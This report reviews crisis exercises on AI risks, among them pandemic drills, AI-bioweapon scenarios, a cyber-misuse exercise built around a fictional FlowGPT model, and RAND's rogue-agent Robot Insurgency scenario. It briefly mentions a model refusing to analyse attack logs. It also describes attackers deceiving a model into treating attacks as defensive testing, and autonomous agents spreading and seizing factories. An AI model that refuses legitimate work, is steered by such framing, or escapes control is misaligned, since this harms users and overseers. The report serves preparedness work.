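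The developer can predict much of what officials will ask. In the table below, the questions about the claim, the lead and national security are based on what participants in Two Moonshots wanted to know. The questions about theft and the company's own plans are additions, but any careful official would probably ask them.

| What officials would ask | What the developer could have ready |
|---|---|
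| Is the claim true? | The test, the complete results including failures, and secure access for government testers to try tasks of their own |
| How long will the lead last? | An estimate of when competitors could do the same, with the reasons for it |
| How does this affect national security? | Results on specific tasks, such as finding flaws in widely used software |
| Could somebody steal the model? | The number of people who can reach the weights, and the findings of the latest security review |
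| What does the company want, and what will it do if the answer is no? | A specific request, and a decision on whether to continue training or release the model without support |

The company's answer to the last question affects how officials interpret all its other answers. A developer that says it will release the model next week regardless gives officials a week to check its claim. If it offers to wait until government testers have finished, its claim is more believable and the government has a reason to finish quickly, provided both sides agree on an end date.

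The law may not set a deadline for the first call. The Californian and European reporting periods described earlier mainly cover breaches and serious harm, and a company that discovers a dangerous capability in its own tests may have had neither. The company should therefore set its own deadline. It might reasonably call within a day of the first credible result, say that the result is preliminary, and offer access for testing within the week. Waiting for certainty would spare the company some embarrassment if the result turned out to be wrong, but officials would have less time to hire experts or warn software makers.

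OpenAI's two-week pause after its preliminary finding about Astra suggests how little time government testers might have. They could do useful work in that time if they already had security clearances, computers and an agreement with the company, but if they had to arrange these first, the pause would probably end before they had run a test.

A developer could rehearse this by playing the second turn of Two Moonshots from its own side. The company's executives play themselves, and a former official plays the National Security Advisor. She first asks for the evidence in the table. Half an hour later she asks the company to postpone its announcement by a month, and then to give the government a copy of the weights. The copy would let officials test the model without the company watching, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal it from. The executives have to decide who may agree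 to such a request, what security they would insist on, and whether they would still agree if a competitor were about to announce the same result.

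## An AI-designed virus, and the pandemic exercises that came before

RAND's Viral Uplift exercises, in which an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic, draw on decades of pandemic exercises run by health officials. Two of the largest, Cygnus in Britain and Crimson Contagion in the United States, took place in the four years before COVID-19. Organisers seldom find out whether their findings were right or whether anyone acted on them in time, but for these two exercises COVID-19 provided much of the answer.

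### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016. According to the official report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), more than 950 people took part. They came from 13 government departments, the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments, the health service, six prisons and eight of the local forums in which councils, police and hospitals plan for emergencies.

The exercise was closer to a functional exercise than a tabletop. Most participants stayed at their usual workplaces, phoned and emailed each other, and held meetings in real time. Ministers and officials attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The Department of Health had prepared two months earlier with a tabletop exercise called Cygnet.

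In the scenario, a flu pandemic could infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 more deaths than usual. The exercise began in the seventh week of the response, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it.

Public Health England concluded that Britain's command structures were sound, but its plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It drew 22 detailed lessons. The plans were spread over many documents, and nobody had an overview of them. Some of the organisations named in the plans no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the swine flu of 2009. Ministers lacked emergency laws to relax rules that would slow the response. Participants discussed mass burials and the rationing of treatment without considering how the public would react.

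Local services also ran out of capacity. One plan was to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that care providers could look after them.

In one respect, the exercise made the country look better prepared than it was. The local groups relied on a few specialists, such as experts on handling large numbers of dead, and some health officials had to advise more than one group. They managed because only eight areas took part, but in a real pandemic every area would have wanted them at once. An AI developer could overestimate its own readiness in the same way if the only employee who understands both virology and the company's records happens to be free during the exercise.

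### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar earlier that year. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations among the participants.

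In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home, and doctors find the first American case in Chicago. The exercise starts 47 days later, when forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital treatment and 586,000 to die. The government has a stockpile of vaccine, but for a different strain.

The main findings were about authority, money and supplies. HHS was supposed to lead the federal response, but it could not assign tasks to other departments or pay them for their help. The law that releases money from FEMA's disaster fund did not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster, so the fund was probably unavailable. HHS estimated it would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified the virus, and would have to ask Congress for it. American factories could not make enough vaccines, masks or needles, and other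 countries would buy what was on the market while HHS waited for funds.

HHS and FEMA also tracked the crisis in different computer systems, and both sent briefings to the White House, where people were unsure which were official. States closed their schools at different times, which caused more confusion.

### What governments had done by 2020

Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed Crimson Contagion, dated his summary of the findings 9 December 2019. Later that month, the first known cluster of COVID-19 cases was identified in Wuhan. In spring 2020, HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons.

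That criticism is unfair about the factories, which nobody could have built in a few weeks, but fairer about authority and money. HHS had set up the exercises because of trouble during the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks. Participants in earlier exercises had already been confused about whether the disaster law applied, so the government had known for some time that this was unresolved.

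In *Biodefense* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 74 exercises that the main federal agencies had held jointly between 2009 and 2019 to prepare for biological emergencies. GAO found that the agencies did not routinely compare the results to look for recurring problems.

Britain had more than three years between Cygnus and COVID-19. In October 2020 the government told Parliament that it had accepted all of Cygnus's 22 recommendations and acted on each (Parallel Parliament, 2020, a website of parliamentary records). It cited a draft bill on pandemic influenza, which it said ministers had been able to adapt quickly. Cygnus had left out family doctors and other primary care, so officials covered them in Exercise Pica in September 2018, which Public Health England's *Final Exercise Report* (2023) describes.

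Other accounts are much less favourable. Harry Lambert reported in the New Statesman in March 2020 that the government had not revised its pandemic plans after Cygnus. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, similarly found in her *Module 1 report* (2024) that the government's only pandemic strategy still dated from 2011, and that officials virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. In its report on Cygnus, Public Health England had suggested reviewing that strategy.

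Ministers may have been right that they had acted on every recommendation, because many required so little. Public Health England often wrote that "consideration should be given" to something, which a department can do in one meeting without closing the gap. The draft bill was different because it gave officials something they could use in an emergency. To find out whether a gap is closed, the organisers have to have staff repeat the part of the exercise that failed and see whether it now works.

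People also can't act on findings they haven't seen. Councils in eight areas took part in Cygnus, but the Inquiry heard evidence that Whitehall kept the lessons secret from local government, Dan Peters reported in The MJ, a magazine for the sector. The public couldn't read the full report until someone leaked it in 2020.

Hallett wants each government to publish its findings within three months of a pandemic exercise and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Public Health England took almost nine months to finish its report on Cygnus. An AI developer could adopt both deadlines, even if it published only a summary.

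### Preparing for influenza

Hallett's best-known conclusion is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's risk register ranked pandemic flu as the most severe civil emergency the country faced, and officials planned for it in detail. They paid too little attention to other diseases and to ways of stopping a disease from spreading. In particular, Britain had no system it could quickly expand for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected.

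The design of Cygnus made this omission hard to notice. The exercise started in week seven of the simulated pandemic and covered treating the sick and keeping services running, so nobody had to decide in week one whether to try to contain the virus. The government acknowledged in its 2020 statement that the exercise was not meant to consider other kinds of pandemic or identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. Crimson Contagion also began almost seven weeks after the first American case.

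Planners chose flu because it was a serious and well-understood threat, and because an exercise about overloaded hospitals needs a scenario with many patients. Many of the findings were also useful for a coronavirus, since hospitals would need masks and HHS would need money and authority in either case. The harm came from treating a plan that worked for flu as a plan for every pandemic.

Designers of AI exercises can make the same mistake. If every biological scenario opens with thousands of people already sick, companies and officials will practise responding to an outbreak but never noticing that somebody is planning one. They may also come to expect one kind of culprit. A lone amateur using a chatbot, a terrorist group with trained virologists and a state laboratory with its own models would leave different evidence. The developer might hold much of the evidence about the amateur but none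 about the state laboratory.

### Viral Uplift

RAND's scenario in Viral Uplift is unusual because the pandemic starts by accident. A virus generated with AI escapes and spreads around the world, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the exercise ten times in its usual two-turn format, with 119 participants in total, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists.

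They therefore faced both a pandemic already under way and the prospect of a second virus, perhaps a deliberate one, from somebody who had seen what the first could do. The lessons of Crimson Contagion would have been useful for the pandemic. But measures against one problem could get in the way of measures against the other. For example, scientists would want to share data on the virus widely to develop a vaccine, and the same data might help whoever was trying to build the next one.

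Shenk, Chessen and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on how they answered a few disputed questions. The first was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI mainly speeds up work that weapons programmes could already do, the government can rely on its existing intelligence agencies and laboratories, with more funding. If AI lets new people make weapons, or makes new kinds of weapon possible, most of the suspects won't be on the old watch lists.

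Participants also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restrictions affect every legitimate biologist as well as people no agency has heard of. Investigating particular groups spares the biologists but works only if somebody already suspects the right group. The government can do both. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported that a later RAND study proposed nine strategies against a range of actors.

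Another dispute was over when the United States should threaten, or act against, a country that is developing such a virus. Threats may discourage a deliberate attack, but they do little to prevent an accident. They could also make accidents more dangerous, because a government that expects retaliation has a reason to hide a leak during the days when a warning would help most. Raj Panjabi, once the White House's top biosecurity official, has since argued that governments need to set clear triggers for action before a crisis (Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*). Viral Uplift suggests that officials would have trouble agreeing on those triggers during a crisis.

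The last dispute was over how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. The pandemic showed how dangerous the technology was, but it also made the technology's medical uses more urgent.

Participants asked for better ways to monitor who was acquiring the capability, more intelligence and counterintelligence, and better biological surveillance with early warning. They ranked biological surveillance highest, which implies considerable doubt that anyone could contain the capability, because surveillance helps mainly once a virus is already infecting people. Their doubt was reasonable in the scenario, where several actors were already close to having such weapons. An American rule would not bind a foreign state with its own models, and closing one company's model would not stop people from downloading another.

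Early warning is also a sensible priority because it works against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. Unlike Britain's plans, it does not depend on guessing the right virus. But it saves lives only if the government can act on the warning. Under the arrangements that Crimson Contagion tested, HHS might have learned of a new virus early and still had to ask Congress for $10 billion before it could order enough vaccine. A president's advisers who ask for better surveillance should check whether HHS would still have to do this.

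### The Munich exercise

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, ran an exercise on AI and biology at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) describe the scenario, a deliberate attack, in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*. In the fictional country of Ankovia, an apocalyptic group called KILL-9 poses as a biotechnology start-up and modifies a common respiratory virus to attack the nervous system.

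The group does this mainly with biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures, rather than on general text. They help scientists design drugs and vaccines, and academics often publish them for anyone to use. This case therefore differs from one in which someone gets help from a commercial chatbot, because there may be no record of what users do with a downloaded tool.

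The exercise had three turns, which NTI calls "moves".

| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | What participants discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus, the design tools and the lack of safeguards on them |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The particular risks and benefits of the tools, once investigators have identified KILL-9 |
| 14 August 2027 | about 857 million | about 60 million | How to prevent another attack, as members of an international commission of inquiry |

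Although 60 million people die in the scenario, the 14 participants spent little of their time managing the outbreak. The pandemic was meant to make a policy discussion feel urgent. This is a legitimate use of an exercise, but it reveals less about emergency response than readers might expect from the death toll.

Participants agreed that the scenario was plausible and that existing institutions could not handle such a threat. None favoured waiting to see what happened. They disagreed more about how much AI helps an attacker. Some stressed that an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skills that no model can supply. One argued that states need AI less because they already have the expertise. Another thought that AI would help terrorists more with attack and governments more with defence.

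Participants saw no feasible way to stop states that decided to use AI in weapons programmes, except by influencing their intentions. A similar doubt lies behind the priorities in Viral Uplift.

Participants most liked "managed access", in which the makers of a powerful design tool check users' identities before letting them in. For the most dangerous tools, users would have to prove their institutional affiliation, show scientific credentials and describe their project. Participants rated this as moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to hold back science if done well. They were less confident about software that screens a tool's output for dangerous designs, and one said such software currently wasn't very good.

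KILL-9, however, would be hard to screen out through managed access, because it has trained virologists, plenty of money and a company that looks real enough for suppliers to sell to it. A credential check would stop many amateurs but might well let this group through. The organisers could have tested managed access by giving participants KILL-9's application, along with a dozen from real laboratories, and asking which ones they would approve.

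The choice of participants probably affected the results too. They included the chief executive and a senior scientist of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, as well as specialists in security, public health and AI policy. None came from a frontier AI developer, so nobody could say from experience how an AI company would find a dangerous user among its customers. Several participants praised the DNA industry's voluntary screening as a model for AI. The comparison is reasonable, but two of the 14 participants worked in that industry.

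FP Analytics published *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024), a report on AI and biosecurity, ten months before NTI and the Munich conference held their exercise. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, supported the report, and the coalition's chair, Jane Halton, later took part in the exercise.

Events have since made the scenarios less remote. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes that scientists have shown AI can be used to produce novel viruses. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

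### Finding the conversations

Suppose health officials find signs of engineering in a new virus and ask AI developers whether one of their models helped make it. A developer whose model helped has to find the relevant conversations, preserve the records and share them with the right people, restrict the model, and warn other developers.

Anthropic already does related work in ordinary misuse cases. Its Threat Intelligence page says that its investigators detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is responsible where they can, ban the accounts and improve the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, some of them biological.

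The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic could not tell from users' conversations whether the research in these cases was legitimate or harmful, because work that leads to vaccines can also help to engineer a pathogen. The company acted anyway, since missing a real attack could do great harm.

After an outbreak, investigators would start with a virus and look for a conversation that might be a year old, among a vast number of others. The search would get harder as soon as scientists published the virus's genome, because thousands of virologists would start asking models about it. The AI company should therefore look first at conversations from before the earliest known case. It would also need biologists who could recognise a relevant question that didn't name the virus.

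Neither exercise is known to have tested this search. In Munich, investigators learned from evidence at KILL-9's compound which tools the group had used, so no developer had to find anything. Participants in Viral Uplift wanted better monitoring of who was acquiring the capability, and developers hold many of the records such monitoring would need. But the participants, as advisers to a president, could ask for those records without finding out whether they existed.

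### Preserving and sharing the records

Decisions that the developer made long before determine whether the records exist. If it automatically deletes conversations after a fixed period, someone has to stop the deletion within hours of the first suspicion. The company should specify in its playbook who may order this, for which accounts, and how to extend the order to records that a cloud provider holds. Counsel will want to keep the order narrow to protect customers' privacy, while investigators will want it broad because they don't yet know which customers matter.

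The company also has to decide who should see the records. Police need names and payment details. Health officials may need to know what changes the model suggested, because this could help them understand the virus and choose treatments. The most useful passages may also be the most dangerous, since they could help someone else make the virus. A sensible company would give the technical passages to a few cleared specialists and keep them out of the general evidence file.

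The first request for the records may come from a foreign government. Ankovia's health ministry would have good reason to want them, but the developer might have no lawful way to send them quickly and no way to check who else would read them. An organiser could introduce this problem with a single inject, a phone call from a foreign health minister whose hospitals are full. The discussions in Munich and in Viral Uplift dealt with higher-level policy questions, and neither set of published findings covers such a call.

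### Restricting the model and warning others

Both exercises came closer to testing how a developer restricts its models than any other part of its work. The Munich participants compared managed access with output screening and other measures, and Viral Uplift's participants argued over whether to restrict models at all. But both groups were choosing policies, not the settings a developer has to choose during an outbreak, probably on the same day.

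The simplest setting would block all questions about virology just when vaccine researchers need answers. In the Munich scenario, AI speeds up their work. Hugging Face had a smaller version of this problem when Anthropic's models refused to analyse its attack logs. WDBO, an American news station, reported that Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research that could also be used to make weapons. A developer with such restrictions needs a quick way to exempt trusted laboratories, and it should list those laboratories before an outbreak. Otherwise, staff will have to check credentials at the height of the pandemic, when an impostor is most likely to slip through.

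The developer also has to decide what to tell its competitors. The person who made the virus may have used several companies' models, and someone refused by one model can try another. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its misuse cases with industry partners where appropriate. After an outbreak, the other companies would want details such as account information, dates and the kind of question asked so that they could search their own records, but they would not need the model's answers.

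A warning could still do harm if it named a customer who turned out to be a vaccine researcher. The developers could agree beforehand on one contact at each company and a standard form for warnings. They could then test this by splitting a set of invented conversations between two companies' records, telling only one company about the virus, and timing how long the other takes to find its half.

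## Criminal misuse of a national model: exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

A criminal gang is more likely to use an AI model to break into computers than to design a biological virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France dealt with this kind of misuse. In each exercise, the model came from a company that the officials' own government had funded.

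RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The exercises were based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Mila's Yoshua Bengio. Each session used RAND's "Day After" format, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. The three sessions had 45 to 60 participants in total, about half as many as Viral Uplift, but they work for governments that might face such a crisis. RAND's summary combines the findings from all three countries.

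### FlowGPT and its rival

In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight competitor appears with few safeguards. Anyone can download its weights and run it.

The first turn resembles a real case. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its model to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the group worked for the Chinese state, and estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the attackers convinced the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The same trick would also work for a criminal gang. Anthropic could detect the group because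 it was using Anthropic's service.

The rival in the second turn is also plausible. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### Acting against a national champion

Ministers who restricted FlowGPT would have to admit that they had failed to oversee a company they had funded, and would damage a business they regarded as a strategic asset. Participants saw this as one of the main difficulties of the first turn.

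But the money also gives the government some influence. Participants suggested using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. This would work best if the government wrote its conditions into the funding agreement at the start. It could require the company to hand over evidence of criminal use within 24 hours and let government testers try the model without its safeguards. A threat to withdraw funding during a crisis is less convincing, because the government would be destroying its own investment.

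The interior minister might be a better choice to enforce the agreement than the economy minister, who chose the company and so has the most to lose from admitting that it is in trouble.

### Relying on the developer's word

The officials had no trustworthy way to test FlowGPT, so they depended on the company's voluntary risk assessments, which might be biased. FlowGPT's developer had a reason to play down what its model could do, unlike the American company in Two Moonshots, which had a reason to exaggerate.

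Government testers can check part of such an assessment. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do a year earlier. The model was also the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) ranks the evaluations by this institute and its American counterpart as the most informative available. A similar test of FlowGPT would have shown ministers what a criminal could do with it.

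The test would not show how many criminals were doing so, or how much damage the model added. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that this lack of evidence on actual misuse is now a more serious problem for governments than uncertainty about capabilities. In the first turn, much of the evidence is in the developer's records, so ministers need both testers and a right to see those records.

Participants named independent testing as a priority. This was to be expected, because one of the organisers does such testing for a living and the scenario was written so that officials would notice the lack of it, but other evidence supports the finding. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, argued in *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* that Europe had legal authority over AI companies but no testing body that both the companies and the security agencies trusted.

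France already had an AI security institute when Germany decided to create one, as the German industry association Bitkom (2026) pointed out. Germany's National Security Council made that decision on 8 June 2026 to fulfil a commitment from 2024, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The institute began work on 31 August with a "virtual" core formed by two existing agencies, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). A German cabinet facing FlowGPT today could call the institute, but building a team that can test a secret model, and persuading companies to allow the tests, will take longer. *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy proposals for Europe from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, which should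 make recruiting easier.

### Why the second turn is harder

In the first turn, the government can pressure one company, which can change the model for every user at once. The developer of the rival open-weight model may also be willing to help, but it no longer controls the copies of the model.

| Measure | Against FlowGPT | Against the open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Close criminals' accounts | Works until they open new ones | Criminals running their own copy have no account |
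| Search records of use | The developer holds them | The criminals hold them |
| Strengthen the safeguards | Applies to all users | Criminals keep the old version |
| Threaten public funding | Possible, at a political cost | The government has no funding to withdraw |
| Repair the systems under attack | Works | Works |

Even in the first turn, safeguards do not stop every attacker. The 2025 update to the safety report found that sophisticated attackers got past them about half the time when given ten attempts. A developer that sees failed attempts can close the account before one succeeds, but nobody but the attacker sees attempts on a downloaded copy.

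The best time to act on an open-weight model is therefore before its developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. Those 11 days might have been enough for a quick test and a request to delay, if a government had testers ready and Moonshot was willing to listen. Kimi K3 solved 32% of the test tasks that involved writing working attacks on a web browser's code, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. Closed models were still well ahead, but *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the gap on cyber tasks as narrowing.

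After publication, a government can ask cloud companies to stop hosting the model, as it could with stolen weights, or forbid its own companies to use it. The United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open models, according to the University of Surrey. Such a ban would do little against this threat, because gangs would keep using the model after law-abiding users such as hospitals had stopped.

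The measures ministers took in the first turn may also start to do harm. If FlowGPT refuses most questions about software flaws, both criminals and security staff who need answers will switch to the rival. The government would have weakened its own company without making anyone safer. Ministers should therefore set a review date for each restriction when they impose it, and review all of them immediately if a comparable open-weight model appears. Closing criminals' accounts would still make sense then, but a broad limit on security questions might not.

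Restricting FlowGPT can still be worthwhile if the government uses the months it gains to repair vulnerable systems. Responders will waste that time if they consider the incident over once the attacks through FlowGPT stop.

### Protecting infrastructure

To protect infrastructure, participants proposed measures ranging from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Simulated attacks are useful in both turns because they find weaknesses that attackers might exploit with any model. But they take time and skilled people, and a careless test can interrupt the service it is meant to protect.

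The officials also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were, so they could not decide whom to help first. The British government has begun some of this work. Its paper *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams used frontier AI to look for unknown flaws in the government's public code. A review for a crisis like FlowGPT would also have to cover hospitals and power companies, which run a lot of private and outdated software.

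Restricting access can also keep a model from defenders. Anthropic dealt with this by giving Mythos to selected organisations to check their own and open-source software. All 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, were based in the United States. A European government that wanted FlowGPT's developer to do the same would need a list of organisations to admit. The baseline assessment would provide one, since the most exposed operators need access most urgently.

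Participants found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than either broad warnings or silence. *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, by the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (April 2026), gave business leaders a broad warning that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare criminal expertise. Such a letter may persuade a board to spend money on security, but during an attack a hospital's IT manager needs to know which product the criminals are exploiting, what to switch off and whom to call. The government needs to know which hospitals use the product before it can send them that information.

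### Sharing intelligence with allies

Participants debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only within small groups of trusted countries or much more widely, even with potential adversaries. A small group can exchange details such as the criminals' accounts and the victims' names with less risk of a leak. But criminals also attack countries outside the group and may use computers hosted there.

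The second turn strengthens the case for sharing widely, because the government best placed to influence the rival's developer is the one in the developer's home country, which may not be an ally. A sensible compromise would be to send technical warnings to everyone and keep the sources and the investigation within the small group. An adversary would also read the warnings, so officials would have the same problem as in Cyber Surprise.

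Participants also found that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. European Union members already have networks for sharing information about cyber incidents, which a cabinet could use on the first day, but those networks may not include the rival's home country.

### What participants wanted to prepare

Participants hoped that the attention and money a crisis attracts would pay for lasting improvements. They named six priorities for preparing beforehand:

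1. Agree on escalation thresholds, so that officials do not spend the crisis debating what they are facing.
2. Review the cyberdefences of infrastructure and government systems.
3. Build an independent capacity to evaluate AI models.
4. Plan targeted messages for the organisations most at risk.
5. Set up international arrangements that governments can activate quickly.
6. Establish regular channels through which developers give information to governments.

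A cabinet could settle the first of these fastest, because it needs no new laboratories and no other country's consent. The other five depend partly on money, companies or allies.

### A worked escalation threshold

The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) calls an incident "large-scale" if it exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two member states. A large-scale incident becomes a "cyber crisis" if it prevents the EU's internal market from working properly or seriously endangers public safety in several countries.

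These definitions suit the scenario of Cyber Europe 2026, an EU exercise with more than 5,000 participants. In it, coordinated attacks halted cargo and stranded trains at borders, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). That is easy to recognize as a crisis. FlowGPT's users might instead carry out a hundred unrelated break-ins, none of them large. The Dutch National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism (NCTV) compares this kind of crisis to a peat fire in its *Nationwide Crisis Response Plan for Digital Crises* (2023). Publishing the rival's weights would not count as an incident under the EU definition, since it does not compromise anybody's data or systems.

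A country organised like the Netherlands could, for example, set a trigger under which officials declare a national crisis if cyberattacks interrupt service for more than four hours at five or more essential operators, such as hospitals, water companies and railways, in one calendar week. The numbers are invented.

The trigger deliberately leaves out AI. Criminals certainly use AI, but Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* notes, in its account of the 2026 safety report, that it is hard to prove AI has made attacks more frequent or severe. If the trigger required such proof, ministers might wait weeks for it, and it would probably come from FlowGPT's developer. Suspected AI involvement should instead determine who comes to the meeting, such as the developer and the government's testers.

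The national cybersecurity centre would count the attacks, and operators would have to report them within hours, whereas several of the legal deadlines for AI developers are days long. Suppose four operators have reported attacks by Friday, and a payment company cannot tell whether its failure was an attack or a fault. Dutch investigators assume malicious intent until they can rule it out, so the centre would count the failure as the fifth attack.

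The National Coordinator then declares the crisis, because that office can already activate the Dutch national crisis structure. Leaving the decision to the ministry that funded FlowGPT would be unwise. If other EU countries are also affected, the presidency of the Council of the EU decides whether to activate the EU's political crisis arrangements.

The threshold of five is a compromise between false alarms and missed crises. Suppose attacks this serious normally happen twice a week on average, at random and independently of each other. The table shows how three thresholds would perform in normal times and if criminals using FlowGPT tripled the average to six.

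| Attacks in a week needed to declare a crisis | False alarms in a normal year | Chance of an alarm in the first week after attacks triple |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 17 | 94% |
| 5 | About 3 | 71% |
| 8 | About 1 every 17 years | 26% |

With a threshold of three, false alarms would bring ministers together every three weeks, and they would soon send their deputies. Repeated public alarms would also needlessly frighten people and damage FlowGPT's developer. With a threshold of eight, the alarm would come about four weeks on average after attacks tripled, and hospitals would go without help until then. Real attacks also cluster, because one flaw in a popular product can affect many operators at once, so thresholds of five and eight would probably produce more false alarms than the table shows.

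A lower, less disruptive level of alert would reduce the problem. After three attacks in a week, the cybersecurity centre could call the developer and the most exposed operators without involving ministers. Seventeen unnecessary rounds of phone calls a year would be tolerable. The centre could do the same whenever somebody publishes the weights of a model that testers think could break into a typical company's network by itself, so that the response to the rival starts before its first victim reports an attack. The testers would need to update their test often, because the UK institute found that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

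The trigger is harder to keep up to date. If the normal number of attacks rose to four a week, a threshold of five would produce an alarm in about 19 weeks of the year, and officials would want to raise it. But if they raise it every time attacks become more common, they will never declare a crisis over a slow increase. They could add a second, fixed trigger, such as 45 attacks in three months. At the original rate there would be 26 attacks in that time, so chance alone would rarely set off the second trigger, while a lasting doubling of attacks probably would.

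## AI agents beyond control: RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, AI agents attack by themselves, and for a week nobody is sure that they are acting alone. By contrast, police could in principle arrest the criminals who used FlowGPT, and ministers could pressure its developer. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the findings that October. The runs used the "Day After" format, with participants again advising the president.

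### Two turns, a week apart

Turn 1 takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power utilities. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but cannot say who is responsible. Participants have to decide how to respond, and their options include military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

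In every run, participants wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Smith and colleagues found that this uncertainty pushed participants towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures that would themselves be disruptive. This is worrying because they favoured drastic action without knowing whom to act against.

In Turn 2, set a week later, participants receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They are undermining economies and armed forces. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their motives.

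A real cabinet would probably not get such a clear attribution within a week. It would more likely hear that one agency was fairly confident and another disagreed. The script removes this uncertainty to let participants discuss the agents, so nobody had to act on a doubtful attribution in Turn 2.

### Who took part

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
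| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The groups were very different. Run 4 consisted entirely of current and former officials, while nine of the 12 people in Run 3 were junior analysts. A concern that came up in all four runs is therefore more convincing than if four similar groups had raised it. When only one or two groups raised a point, Smith and colleagues do not say which ones, so readers can't tell whether it came from former deputy secretaries or from junior analysts.

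RAND recruited participants from government, think tanks, universities and its own staff. They repeatedly concluded that they would need help from companies, but RAND had not recruited anyone from an AI developer or a utility who could tell them what help was possible.

### Why attribution decided the response

Participants considered the attack an act of war if China had launched it. The United States would need to respond assertively to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the president would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help immediately, because both countries would have to lock down their networks to keep the agents from spreading.

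The president could not do all of this at once. It would be very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network security. Changing course later would also be difficult. Chinese leaders who had watched American forces approach for three days might see a request to lock down their networks as preparation for an attack. But if China was the attacker, an offer to work together could show it which American networks were still vulnerable.

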